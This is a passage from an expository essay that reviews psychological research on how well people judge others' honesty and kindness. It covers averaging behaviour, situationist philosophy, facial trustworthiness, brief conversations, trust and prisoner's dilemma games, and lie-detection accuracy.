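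Job performance is an imperfect criterion because it is often measured by a supervisor's appraisal. A charming employee may get a favorable personality rating from a colleague and a favorable appraisal from the supervisor, and the two will correlate whether or not the work is good. Grades are less open to this objection, since the friends who rate a student's personality don't usually grade the student's exams.

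Grades and appraisals also cover more behaviour than the money games do. A student's average grade reflects several years of turning up, revising and handing in essays, whereas a Dictator Game may consist of a single decision made in a minute. Much of the disagreement about whether people have a stable character results from this difference.

### Why a single act is hard to predict

Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without any risk of being caught. In one procedure, the researchers secretly copied the children's test answers before returning the papers for the children to mark themselves. They then compared the marked papers with the copies to see who had changed an answer. Other tests took place at games or at home. Cheating in one setting did not predict cheating in another well, so Hartshorne and May concluded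 that honesty depends largely on the situation and is hardly a general trait.

But we would expect weak correlations between single acts even if some children are much more honest than others. Whether a girl changes an answer on a test depends partly on how honest she is, but also on whether she revised, how much her parents care about marks and whether her neighbour is doing it. Those other influences will be different on the next test. The psychologist Seymour Epstein therefore argued in 1979 that researchers should average a person's behaviour over many occasions, so that such influences tend to cancel out.

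The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. If k acts correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of their average is

reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this average and the average of another k acts of the same kind. If single acts of honesty correlate at only .20, the formula gives a reliability for ten acts of (10 × .20) / (1 + 9 × .20) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ .71. A researcher who watched a child on ten occasions could predict the child's average conduct on ten more quite well, even though any one act predicts little about another.

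To see why, suppose that 20% of the variation in each act comes from the child's lasting honesty and 80% from the occasion. When ten acts are averaged, honesty's part stays at 20 because the child's honesty doesn't change between acts. The occasion's part falls to a tenth, or 8, because stronger and weaker temptations tend to offset each other. Honesty then accounts for 20 parts in 28, which is again .71.

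A character rating also appears less accurate when it is compared with only a few acts. Suppose a friend's ratings correlate at .50 with people's true average honesty, which would make her a better judge than most. The table shows how closely her ratings would match those people's observed behaviour if single acts correlate at .20 with one another.

| Acts observed per person | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the friend's rating |
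|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .22 |
| 5 | .56 | .37 |
| 10 | .71 | .42 |
| 50 | .93 | .48 |

This good judge looks barely better than a guesser when tested against a single act. Ratings could therefore capture a fair amount about character and still show only small correlations with behavior in the money games. This arithmetic may also help explain why ratings predict grades better, since grades combine years of conduct.

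This explanation applies much less to the students and peers in Bollich's dissertation, because her measure already combined many clips from several days. If their reports had been as good as the hypothetical friend's, they should have matched the steadier behaviours reasonably well.

For averaging to work, the occasions must also differ in the ways that matter. Fifty observations of a child in the same classroom with the same teacher give a very reliable measure of how honest she is in that classroom, but she could behave quite differently at home.

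### Is there a character to judge?

The philosopher Doris accepts that people behave consistently within a narrow kind of situation, but he denies that most people have what he calls robust traits. Someone with robust honesty would behave honestly across a wide variety of situations, including those that make honesty difficult. Doris thinks a person is more likely to have a collection of local traits, such as honesty at home and dishonesty at work. A friend who sees this person only at home and calls them honest is generalising from one part of their life.

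Doris and other situationist philosophers rely heavily on experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people acted. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Moral Character* describes the best-known ones. People who had just found a dime in a phone booth were far more likely than others to help someone who dropped some papers. Seminary students on their way to give a talk about helping those in need came across a man slumped over and groaning, and those running late helped much less often. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, the great majority of participants gave what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to a screaming man because an experimenter politely told them to.

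These experiments show that circumstances strongly affect how many people help. They provide little evidence about whether the same people tend to be more helpful across situations, because the researchers watched each participant in only one. Being late could make every seminarian less helpful and still leave the kindest of them kinder than the rest. Critics also object that the situationists judge character by behaviour alone. A helpful person may sensibly keep a promise instead of stopping to pick up a stranger's dropped papers. Many of Milgram's participants protested while they obeyed, and some told him afterwards that they had been certain it was wrong. Acting against one's own judgement in this way is weakness of will, which Aristotle counted as a distinct condition of character.

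Doris was one of the researchers behind *Eavesdropping on Character*, whose results bear on his own argument. On average, the 14 moral behaviours correlated at .52 across weekends ten weeks apart, and the wearers' use of neutral words such as articles and prepositions correlated at .45. The habits of the assistants who coded the clips probably inflated the .52 but not the .45, because a computer counted the words. Even so, the results for affection and criticism alone show that people differ in lasting ways in how they treat others. Bollich and colleagues add that this could be because people's situations stay the same. A man who lives with someone he finds maddening will criticise a good deal every weekend, but might stop if he moved out. The study measured consistency over time, whereas Doris doubts that people are consistent across different kinds of situation.

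Christian Miller, another philosopher, takes a position between Doris's and the ordinary view, and Westra argues against it. Miller thinks that people do have stable traits that influence them across many situations, but that most of these traits are neither virtues nor vices. His minimum standard for compassion is that a person typically tries to help when the need is obvious and helping takes very little effort. After reviewing dozens of experiments, he concludes that most people don't meet even this standard. They help when they feel guilty, when they are in a good mood or when others will admire them for it, and they hold back when they fear embarrassment. Miller calls this set of tendencies a mixed trait. It is stable and differs from person to person, but no everyday word describes it. On his view, people who call a friend compassionate are therefore usually mistaken, however well they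 know the friend.

Westra replies that if Miller were right, people would constantly disagree about one another's character. He compares the situation to a town whose doctors know of only two viruses, while most of their patients have a third that causes some symptoms of each. Different doctors would keep giving the same patient different diagnoses. But people who judge character agree with one another reasonably well, and their ratings predict behaviour such as fair division in the Dictator Game. Westra concludes that words such as "honest" and "kind" must refer to something real.

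This reply only partly succeeds. Westra relies on Helzer and colleagues' finding that judges largely agree about a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but most of that agreement was about what people in general are like. Informants in the same study hardly agreed at all about honesty, which is close to the confusion in the imaginary town. Correlations also can't show whether anyone meets Miller's standard, because they only measure how people compare with one another. Everyone who knows Maria might correctly judge her more generous than her sister, and Miller could still say that neither is generous.

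Westra's better argument is that in most of the experiments Miller relies on, the person who needed help was a stranger, often an actor working for the researchers. People judge someone's compassion from other evidence, such as whether he drives his brother to the airport or sits with a colleague who has had bad news. Westra cites estimates that people spend about 60% of their social time on the 15 people closest to them. In diary studies of lying, people told most of their minor lies to casual acquaintances, and they found lying to friends and relatives more serious and more distressing. So a man could be reliably kind and honest with people close to him and still fail Miller's test when he meets a stranger.

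A critic might answer that compassion limited to one's own circle isn't really compassion. A utilitarian, for instance, would say that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's. Westra allows that this may be so, but points out that Miller's complaint is different. The critic thinks ordinary people's standard for compassion is too low, whereas Miller thinks they misapply a standard that is basically right.

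If Westra is right that people judge compassion from how someone treats those around them, their judgments should correlate with that person's kind acts in daily life. Westra mentions Bollich and colleagues' recordings as one way to measure such acts. Bollich's dissertation had already come close to this test, and it gives the prediction little support. The peers in her study reported on particular behaviours rather than on compassion as a whole, so a more direct test might still give it more support. For now, the evidence that friends can judge moral character is strongest for money games and reports of misconduct, and weakest for the everyday behaviour that Westra has in mind.

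### The act that matters most

Averaging someone's acts shows what they are usually like. But people often want to predict a single act, such as whether a business partner will empty the joint account or a friend will keep a dangerous secret under pressure. With a single act, the chance circumstances of the occasion are not averaged out. If any two acts correlate at .20, the average of ten past acts predicts one further act at .38. Even perfect knowledge of someone's average conduct would raise this only to .45.

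These figures also depend on the assumption that the decisive act is of the same kind as the acts people have already seen, and it may not be. Tom, the shop assistant in the earlier example, might give correct change for ten years because a few coins aren't worth the risk to him. His record is good evidence of how he will handle small sums next year, but weaker evidence of what he would do alone with a month's takings and a debt he can't pay. To address this, the HEXACO questionnaire includes a question about whether people would steal a million dollars if they were sure of never being caught, but hardly anyone has had the chance to find out what they would do.

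Researchers can't easily fill the gap by studying decisive acts. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that donating a kidney, saving a life or killing someone may reveal a great deal about a person, but such acts are too rare to distinguish among the morally typical people who make up the great majority. Trying to uncover more common but hidden wrongs, such as underpaying taxes, might be an unethical invasion of privacy.

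The rarity of serious wrongdoing also makes a fairly good judge's suspicions hard to act on. Suppose that 10 employees in a company of 1,000 would embezzle money if they had the chance. A manager who knows them all has a 66% chance of judging each one correctly, which is Kenny's estimate for judges who know a person well. She will suspect about 7 of the 10 embezzlers and about 337 of the 990 honest employees, so only about one in fifty of the people she suspects would embezzle.

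## How well do strangers judge honesty and kindness?

The manager in that example knew her staff, but people often have to decide whether to trust someone they have just met or seen only in a photograph. Kenny's estimate that first impressions are right 58 times in 100 covers personality in general. How well strangers judge honesty and kindness in particular depends a good deal on what they get to see.

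### Faces

People form an impression of someone's trustworthiness from a glimpse of a photograph, and they act on it. According to Sutherland and Young (2022), how trustworthy a face looks can predict consumers' choices and whom people lend money to online.

Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, tested whether such impressions are right. They photographed 46 students with neutral expressions and then kept them busy with surveys. At the end, an experimenter gave each student five minutes to answer as many exam questions as possible and promised $100 to whoever got the most right. The experimenter set a timer, left the room and watched through a one-way mirror behind blinds. When the timer rang, 26 of the 46 students kept working.

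Fifty students at another university then rated the photographs for trustworthiness. Any two raters agreed only modestly (an average correlation of .20), but the average of all fifty ratings was very reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average from another fifty raters would correlate .93 with it. Yet the average rating was practically unrelated to whether the photographed student had cheated (.06). The raters did better at judging extraversion from the same photographs (.30 with the photographed students' self-ratings) and perhaps intelligence (.28 with their exam scores).

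The raters evidently agreed on what a trustworthy person looks like, but this didn't help them identify the cheaters. But the study used only 46 faces, so it could have missed a weak correlation. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about -.23 and .34. Rule and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they looked at these faces. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in judging trustworthiness, was related to how trustworthy the students looked but not to whether they had cheated.

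In one more encouraging earlier study, people rated America's most wanted criminals as less trustworthy than recipients of honours such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Rule and colleagues suspected that the raters were reacting to the mug shots. They compared 38 Peace Prize winners with 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested, showing some raters the celebrities' mug shots and others the celebrities' publicity photographs. Raters who saw the mug shots gave the celebrities 3.1 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the laureates 4.2. Those who saw the publicity photographs gave both groups about 4.0, so the laureates also looked slightly less trustworthy when they didn't appear alongside mug shots.

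Raters also failed to distinguish 15 executives convicted of fraud from 15 others in the same industries, or 25 soldiers convicted of war crimes from 25 who had received the Purple Heart. These comparisons are weaker evidence because an executive without a conviction may not have been caught, and American soldiers receive the Purple Heart for being wounded, which has little to do with honesty.

Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, gave judges a financial reason to judge accurately. In their trust game, two players start with 12 Swiss francs each. The first can send 10 francs to the second. If the first player does, the experimenter triples the money and the second player decides how much of the 30 francs to return. The researchers photographed 31 people and recorded how much each returned over five rounds.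 On average they returned less than 7 francs, so trusting them lost money.

When 56 students saw these photographs and played as the first player, they tended to send money to people whose faces they found trustworthy, but those people were no more generous than the rest. Over 31 rounds, the students' choices were worth 257 francs on average, compared with 260 francs for trusting at random and 310 for never trusting anybody. Another 75 students saw versions of the faces that the researchers had subtly reshaped by computer. These students were much more likely to trust a person whose face had been made to look more trustworthy, although the person's behaviour was the same.

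A player might send money out of politeness, without expecting any back, so in a second study Jaeger and colleagues asked 266 students only to predict how much each person would return, and paid them for accuracy. Their predictions were unrelated to what people had returned, whether or not the photographs included hair and other features outside the face. The photographs showed only 31 people, and the judges were all students in Zurich, so other faces or judges might give different results.

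Several earlier trust-game studies found that people were correct about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Jaeger and colleagues point out that many of those studies used the same set of photographs, and that some deliberately chose the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that faces reveal trustworthiness. If everyone trusted people with a certain kind of face, selfish people with that face could exploit that trust, and the face would stop being a valid cue.

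Foo and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the research in two meta-analyses and found some accuracy, but not much. Across faces, the correlation between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were was .14, or about 57 right in 100 by Funder's conversion. Across judges, the figure was .27. The .14 measures how strongly looks and conduct go together, while the .27 measures whether judges do better than chance, so the larger figure doesn't mean that people are twice as accurate.

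*A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* (Carney, Colvin and Hall, 2007) explains that the size of an accuracy correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Some average the judges' ratings of each target before comparing them with the criterion, while others score each judge separately. Averaging usually gives the higher figure because individual errors cancel out. In Rule and colleagues' study, the averaged ratings of extraversion had an accuracy of .30, compared with .16 for a typical single rater. We would therefore expect the .27 to be below .14 if it had been calculated for a typical single judge.

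The most likely explanation is that the .27 measures how consistently judges beat chance, which can be high even when they beat it by very little. Suppose each judge sorts 50 faces into trustworthy and untrustworthy, and the judges average 52% correct when guessing would give 50%. Luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point advantage by 7 gives 0.29, which a common formula converts to a correlation of about .27. On average, these judges would get only one more face right than someone guessing, so the .27 shouldn't be read as meaning that judges get 63 or 64 faces right in 100.

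Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be useful in practice. Judges were better at detecting aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than honesty, agreeableness, criminality or whether someone would return money.

### A few minutes of conversation

Lee and colleagues (2026) caution that it is unclear whether judgments from photographs extend to everyday encounters. Photographs leave out most of what people notice when they meet, including voices, jokes and questions, which might reveal more about a person than a face does.

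Carney, Colvin and Hall tested how much watching someone helps people judge them. They filmed pairs of students, each a man and a woman, getting acquainted for five minutes. They then showed clips of 30 of these students to 334 judges, who each rated ten students. Some judges saw five seconds of a conversation, and others saw longer clips, up to the full five minutes. For personality, the researchers measured accuracy against an average of ratings by the students themselves, their peers and their parents. The table gives the average judge's accuracy for three of the traits.

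| | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 45 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraversion** | .22 | .41 | .46 | .52 | .55 |
| **Conscientiousness** | .21 | .26 | .28 | .34 | .39 |
| **Agreeableness** | .04 | .09 | .12 | .17 | .21 |

Agreeableness is the trait in the study closest to kindness, since judges rated it with the words "sympathetic", "kind", "trusting" and "pleasant". They judged it less accurately than any of the other seven qualities, which included intelligence and mood. They were barely better than guessing after five seconds, and after five minutes they would be right about 60 times in 100, compared with 77 or 78 for extraversion.

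Accuracy for agreeableness rose with longer clips, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance and only 24 judges saw the full five minutes. For most of the other qualities, judges did better with clips from the middle or end of the conversation than from the first minute, perhaps because the students had relaxed by then. The timing made no clear difference for agreeableness.

Funder's model suggests why. A talkative person will almost always talk during five minutes with a stranger, so the conversation is full of cues to extraversion. But almost everyone is pleasant to a student they have just met, whether or not they are kind to people who need something from them. Watching someone for longer helps only if they do something that an unkind person wouldn't do.

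*Partners among Strangers* (Kentrou, Buczny and colleagues, 2026) covers honesty, which Carney and colleagues did not study. Its 297 participants were adults who had never met. They joined online groups of four to six, talked to each of the others by video for three minutes, and rated one another's personality after each conversation. The researchers used the Social Relations Model to separate what the target, the judge and the pair contributed to the ratings.

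| | Target | Judge | Pair and random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraversion** | 31% | 17% | 52% |
| **Honesty-Humility** | 8% | 29% | 64% |

People largely agreed about who was outgoing, but hardly at all about who was honest and modest. Ratings of Honesty-Humility depended much more on the rater than on the person being rated. After each pair had also worked together on a short task, the share of the variation in these ratings explained by who was being rated rose only to 12%.

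Participants rated each trait with a single question, so these figures are rough. For Honesty-Humility, they rated people from 1 (insincere, unfair, greedy and immodest) to 9 (sincere, fair, greed-avoidant and modest). A participant who found someone sincere but boastful had to combine both opinions in one number. Random error in a single answer also makes the target's share look smaller than it is. But Kentrou and colleagues got similar results when they added separate ratings of how honest and how sincere people seemed, so the wording of one question probably isn't the main reason for the low agreement.

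The study measured how much judges agreed, but did not check whether the people who seemed honest were honest. Low agreement still limits how accurate a single judge can be. Only the target's part of a rating can reflect what someone is like with people in general, so a judge's accuracy can't exceed the square root of that part's share. For Honesty-Humility, the limit is √.08, or .28, which is 64 right in 100. For extraversion, it is .56, or 78 right in 100. A judge would reach these limits only if everything the judges agreed on were true.

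These shaky impressions still influenced people's choices. When Kentrou and colleagues asked participants whom they wanted as a partner for a joint task, they favored people whom everyone found outgoing and competent. A general reputation for honesty made no detectable difference, perhaps because the groups agreed so little about it. But participants were keener to work with someone they found unusually honest, compared with both how they saw others and how others saw that person. So people do look for honesty in a partner, but after three minutes they mostly rely on an opinion that nobody else in the group shares.

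### What the judge brings to the rating

If judges disagree so much about the same strangers, some of what they report must come from the judges themselves. In Thielmann, Rau and Locke's *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*, 2,287 German adults rated the same ten strangers from mock Facebook profiles, which showed little more than a name, a date of birth, a home town and two pictures. Because everyone saw the same profiles, the profiles could not explain differences between the judges' average ratings. These differences accounted for 20% of the variation in ratings of Honesty-Humility, the largest share for any of the six HEXACO traits, but only 8% for extraversion.

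People's judgments of strangers partly reflect assumed similarity, the tendency to see others as like oneself. Judges who described themselves as honest and modest tended to see strangers that way too, with a correlation of .19. But some people think well of everyone, themselves included, which could produce the same pattern. Controlling for this general positivity reduced the correlation to .14. It was smaller still, at .05, when the judges' self-descriptions came from a longer personality questionnaire they had filled in five months earlier. In a second study, 3,563 people who watched videos of strangers also assumed some similarity beyond general positivity, especially on traits linked to values.

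Earlier studies, taken together, had found assumed similarity of .42 on Honesty-Humility, considerably higher than the newer figures. A correlation of .19 means judges' own honesty explains only about 4% of the differences in how honest they find strangers on average. We therefore can't infer much about someone's honesty from how suspicious they are of strangers.

General positivity seems to matter more. In Thielmann and colleagues' first study, judges who found the strangers honest also found them gentle and sympathetic, with a correlation of .73 between the two average ratings. The correlation was only .35 when the same people described themselves on the same scales. Judges who were outgoing or agreeable tended to rate strangers more favourably on every trait.

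These habits can persist after people have met. In Kentrou and colleagues' study, participants who rated everyone as honest after the first conversation tended to do so again after the joint task. The consistency of this tendency was .72, higher than for any other trait. If one interviewer finds every candidate trustworthy and another finds none trustworthy, a candidate's chances will depend on which interviewer they meet.

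### Predicting what a partner will do

In the studies described so far, judges mostly watched people who had no particular reason to mislead them. Economists and psychologists have also used a game called the prisoner's dilemma to test judges who face someone with a motive to deceive. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they might get $2 each, and if both defect, $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who intends to defect therefore gains by seeming cooperative beforehand.

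In an experiment published in 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had groups of three people talk for half an hour before playing a game in which they chose whether to cooperate. The players knew that the game was coming and could make nonbinding promises to cooperate. They then predicted one another's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main features of the experiment in three studies and combined the results with all the other replications they knew of. The combined results also showed that people can predict a partner's choice after a brief interaction, even when the partner has a reason to deceive them.

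Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) reported a different result in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*. The content of the conversation may explain the difference. People who talk about the game can ask each other what they plan to do and notice who avoids the question, while small talk about studies or the weather may give no clue to whether someone will cooperate. This explanation would fit the results for agreeableness, where accuracy improved only slowly with more minutes of pleasant conversation.

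Even the successful predictions may not be judgments of character. Two people who got on well may both decide to cooperate, and each may expect the other to do the same. Both would then predict correctly without having learned how the other treats people in general. Similarly, someone who would defect against a stranger may cooperate with a partner after promising to, and the partner can predict this from the promise alone.

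"Better than chance" also needs a sensible definition of chance. If three-quarters of players cooperate, a judge who always predicts cooperation will be right 75% of the time without noticing anything about the players. But that judge will miss every defector, and defectors are the most important people to identify.

It is also unclear why anyone should be able to spot defectors. If cooperative people could reliably recognise one another, they could work together and avoid being exploited. But a defector who learned to imitate them would then do best. Manson and colleagues describe one possible outcome as an evolutionary arms race, in which deceivers get better at seeming cooperative and other people get better at suspecting them. This could produce a population in which most pairs cooperate and exploitation is rare. People could then be right to trust most of those they talk to and still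 be poor at picking out the defectors.

### Written answers to interview questions

A job interviewer can ask about situations where character matters, which people making small talk usually don't do. In a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral dissertation, *Text-Based Unethical Behavior Forecasting*, Kim (2017) tested whether strangers can judge moral character from written answers to such questions. The judges never saw or heard the people they were judging, so looks and voice couldn't influence them.

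Kim wrote two questions for the first experiment. One asked about a mistake the person had made at work, how they felt, what they did and what they learned. Kim reasoned that people prone to unethical behaviour feel less guilt and so would have less to say about it, even if they never admitted to anything. The other asked about a difficult dilemma at work and what the person considered when deciding what to do. Kim expected people of good character to mention the effects on others more often.

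The targets were 195 adults who took part in the study at a mobile laboratory parked in Pittsburgh. Each answered one of the questions as if applying for a dream job, and was told to be honest but to come across as the best possible candidate. They also had five minutes to solve up to 20 number puzzles, at 25 cents per correct solution. They put their worksheets in a recycling bin and then reported their scores. The researchers used a hidden code to retrieve each worksheet and compare the real score with the claimed one.

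Kim then gave the answers to 102 judges. They read a description of high and low moral character, which mentioned guilt and concern for others, and rated the writers' moral character from 1 to 5. About 15 judges rated each answer, and Kim averaged their ratings. In this experiment and later ones, including a survey outside the laboratory, groups of judges like these predicted unethical behaviour from what people had written.

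Averaging was important because it tends to cancel out differences between lenient and strict judges. But it can't fully explain the success, because Rule and colleagues averaged fifty ratings of each face and still couldn't identify the cheaters. The answers must have contained something relevant to character that the photographs lacked. An employer with a single interviewer would probably judge character less accurately from the same answers.

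In later studies, Kim asked judges to rate both particular traits and overall moral character. Ratings of conscientiousness and guilt proneness predicted unethical behaviour better than overall ratings did. Different questions revealed different traits, so predictions improved when judges rated the trait that a question was suited to reveal. This supports Sun and Schwitzgebel's advice to measure something narrower than overall goodness.

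The more the targets wanted to make a good impression, the less useful their self-ratings were compared with the judges' ratings. When this motivation was strongest, only the judges' ratings predicted unethical behaviour. It is easier for applicants to tick "strongly agree" next to a flattering statement than to invent a convincing account of a past mistake and the guilt they felt about it. Kim also argues that strangers can sometimes judge better than friends, who want to believe good things about people they like. That fits Leising and colleagues' evidence that informants who liked a target less were more accurate.

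Judges' ratings of Honesty-Humility predicted unethical behaviour less well than their ratings of the other traits. This is surprising, since self-rated Honesty-Humility was the best predictor of cheating in Hilbig and colleagues' experiments. The puzzle task may partly explain the result. In Kim's first experiment, even targets' self-rated Honesty-Humility did not reliably predict who would overstate their score, although their self-rated conscientiousness did. Targets could gain at most $5, which may not have tempted greedy people much more than others.

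Kim also found a problem in how judges interpreted the answers. Their ratings of sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed did not go together, although these are supposed to be parts of one trait. Judges saw greed somewhat positively, and they thought the people they considered greedier were also more conscientious. For example, a candidate who writes about giving up every weekend to win a sales bonus may seem hard-working, and a reader who admires the effort may not consider what else the candidate would do for the money.

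## Can people tell when someone is lying?

Kim's judges formed an opinion of a writer's character without having to decide whether the writer's story was true. In ordinary life, judging someone's honesty partly means noticing when they lie. Researchers who study lie detection can check the accuracy of these judgments unusually well, because they often arrange the lies themselves and so know which statements are false.

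*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical experiment, 16 people each made one statement of just under a minute. About 41 judges then watched the recordings and called each statement a lie or the truth. The judges had no training or equipment and had not met the speakers before the study. Usually half the statements were lies, so a judge who guessed would get 50% right.

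On average, judges classified about 54% of statements correctly. They were right about 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, slightly worse than chance. This gap comes from truth bias, the tendency to believe what one is told more often than the evidence warrants. Judges called about 57% of the statements true when only about half were. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths, which suggests that they were more suspicious rather than better at telling lies from truths.

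Police officers, psychiatrists, job interviewers and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people who judged the same statements. A few studies reported average accuracy of around 70%, but these were mostly small, and Bond and DePaulo think chance most likely explains these results.

People may be bad at spotting lies partly because they expect a liar to fidget, avoid eye contact and seem tormented by guilt. Most liars feel little guilt, and an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can look tormented too. People who watched video without sound were right only 50.5% of the time. Those who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker.

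*I Told You So!* cites an analysis of 158 possible cues to lying, which found that nearly three-quarters had no connection with it and most of the others only a weak one. Liars do tend to give less detail and contradict themselves more. Judges also rely on impressions that have little to do with truthfulness. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of .59 between how incompetent people seemed and how deceptive judges thought they were. A nervous new employee who gives a muddled account of a missing parcel may therefore seem like a thief.

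### Why believing people usually works

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that it is usually sensible to believe people. According to his truth-default theory, summarised in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and others believe them unless something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a statement that contradicts known facts or a warning from somebody else. Without a trigger, listeners don't usually consider that a statement might be false.

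Levine at first attributed truth bias to lazy thinking. He changed his mind because most statements are true, and because people could hardly communicate if they had to check everything they heard. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which the average person lies several times a day, but Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* calls such averages misleading. In his surveys with Kim Serota and others, most people lied infrequently and a few told most of the lies.

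Suppose 50 of every 1,000 statements are lies, and a judge, Hannah, does as well as the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's analysis.

| | Hannah calls it a lie | Hannah calls it true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lies** | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| **Truths** | 367 | 583 | 950 |
| **Total** | 391 | 609 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 391 statements that Hannah calls lies are lies, or about 6%. Since 5% of all the statements are lies, a statement she calls a lie is barely more likely to be one than a statement picked at random. She judges 607 statements correctly. Someone who believed every statement would judge 950 correctly but catch no lies.

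The same calculation explains why an accuracy of 54% applies only to experiments in which about half the statements are lies. Levine and Hee Sun Park put the relationship into a formula:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Hannah judges 54% of statements correctly when half are true and half are lies. She judges 61% correctly when 95% are true, although she is no better at telling truths from lies.

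The example assumes that Hannah is as wary as a judge in an experiment, who knows that some statements are false. In everyday conversation she would probably flag far fewer truths and far fewer lies. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* puts people's accuracy at detecting lies on the spot close to zero when nothing has made them think of deception. Bond and DePaulo add that liars who can choose their moment should lie where people are most trusting. Believing people is therefore a good policy when most people are honest and a mistake does little harm, but a poor one for a bank clerk asked to empty a pensioner's account.

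### People who seem honest

In a second analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges differ very little in how well they detect lies, but speakers differ greatly in how believable they seem. We therefore have little reason to rely on one person's opinion of someone's honesty over another's. Judges do differ in how readily they believe people. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication study in which more trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no more accurate.

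A speaker's honest demeanour, Levine's term for how believable they generally seem, depends on a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions and has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. He also reports that people who seem sincere to one audience also seem sincere to others, even in different cultures.

In experiments published in 2011, Levine and colleagues chose recordings of speakers according to how honest they seemed. Judges did well on sets where truthful speakers seemed honest and liars seemed dishonest, but did much worse than chance on sets where the reverse was true. The judges were equally skilled in both cases, so the difference came from whether the speakers' manner was misleading.

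Demeanour can affect whom listeners believe and still leave their average accuracy close to 50%. Suppose listeners believe Priya 80% of the time and Marcus 40% of the time, whether or not either of them is lying. They will be right about 80% of Priya's truths and 20% of her lies, and about 40% of Marcus's truths and 60% of his lies, which averages 50% for each speaker. The listeners largely agree that Priya is more honest than Marcus, but they have no grounds for thinking so. Adding more listeners wouldn't help, because they would probably find her sincere too, and so might a parole board deciding whether to release her.

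Levine thinks accuracy is slightly above 50% because a few people are such bad liars that they usually give themselves away. If listeners always judged 8 speakers in 100 correctly and guessed about the other 92, they would be right 54% of the time. Later evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analysed more than 45,000 judgments of speakers who had each made several statements, so it could separate the effect of the speaker from that of the statement. Some statements were easier to judge than others, but no speakers were easier to judge in general. Differences between judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. These results are still compatible with Levine's work on demeanour, because someone who seems honest is easy to judge when telling the truth but hard to judge when lying, and so is no easier to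 judge overall.

Levine's results seem to conflict with those of Kentrou and colleagues, whose participants hardly agreed about who was honest after three-minute conversations. This may be because Levine's judges all watched the same recordings, while each of Kentrou's participants had a separate conversation with the target. Levine's judges also decided whether a statement was true, whereas Kentrou's participants rated the broader trait of Honesty-Humility. An honest manner may make individual statements more believable without giving someone a general reputation for good character.

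### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Students who lie about a film for an experiment have little to lose, and critics of this research argue that people who lie about a crime or an affair are under more strain and show more signs of lying. Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, and in these, lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers were more motivated. But across the whole body of research, judges were no more accurate with motivated speakers, and found them less believable whether or not they were lying. Studies of high-stakes lies, and of lies between people who have known each other for a long time, have also found accuracy within a few points of 50%.

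Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that researchers measure the wrong thing. They think people do register lies, but mostly in unconscious reactions, and often hold back from accusing anyone because an accusation could damage a relationship or a reputation. On this view, detection improves when missing a lie would be dangerous or when an accusation would carry little risk. Bond and DePaulo's figures can't refute the claim about unconscious reactions because they exclude studies that measured lie detection indirectly. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* rejects that claim and argues that people believe by default at the unconscious level too. Even if ten Brinke and colleagues are right, an unconscious reaction is of limited use to someone deciding whether to sign a contract.

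A few people may also be experts at detecting lies. Gary Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise*, showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons and identified two correctional officers who were over 80% accurate in a first assessment. But if a researcher tests enough people, a few will score high by luck, so such cases can't show that the skill is common.

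A more serious objection is that judges in these experiments have to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo share this concern and cite a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues that asked people how they had discovered a lie. People rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while lying. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else, and in other cases the liar confessed. These accounts cover only the lies that people discovered, and nobody knows how many they missed. But they suggest that old friends can know more than strangers about someone's honesty, even if they are no better at spotting a lie as it is told, because they have had years to find out about lies.

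### Better questions and checkable facts

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Levine found that observers are more likely to believe a person who has been questioned than one who gives an identical answer unprompted, but are no more accurate at judging whether the person is lying. The questions have to draw out useful information, such as details that can be checked. If Nadia asks Tom whether he took money from the till, he can say no. If she asks which customers he served after four o'clock and what they paid, she can compare his answer with the receipts.

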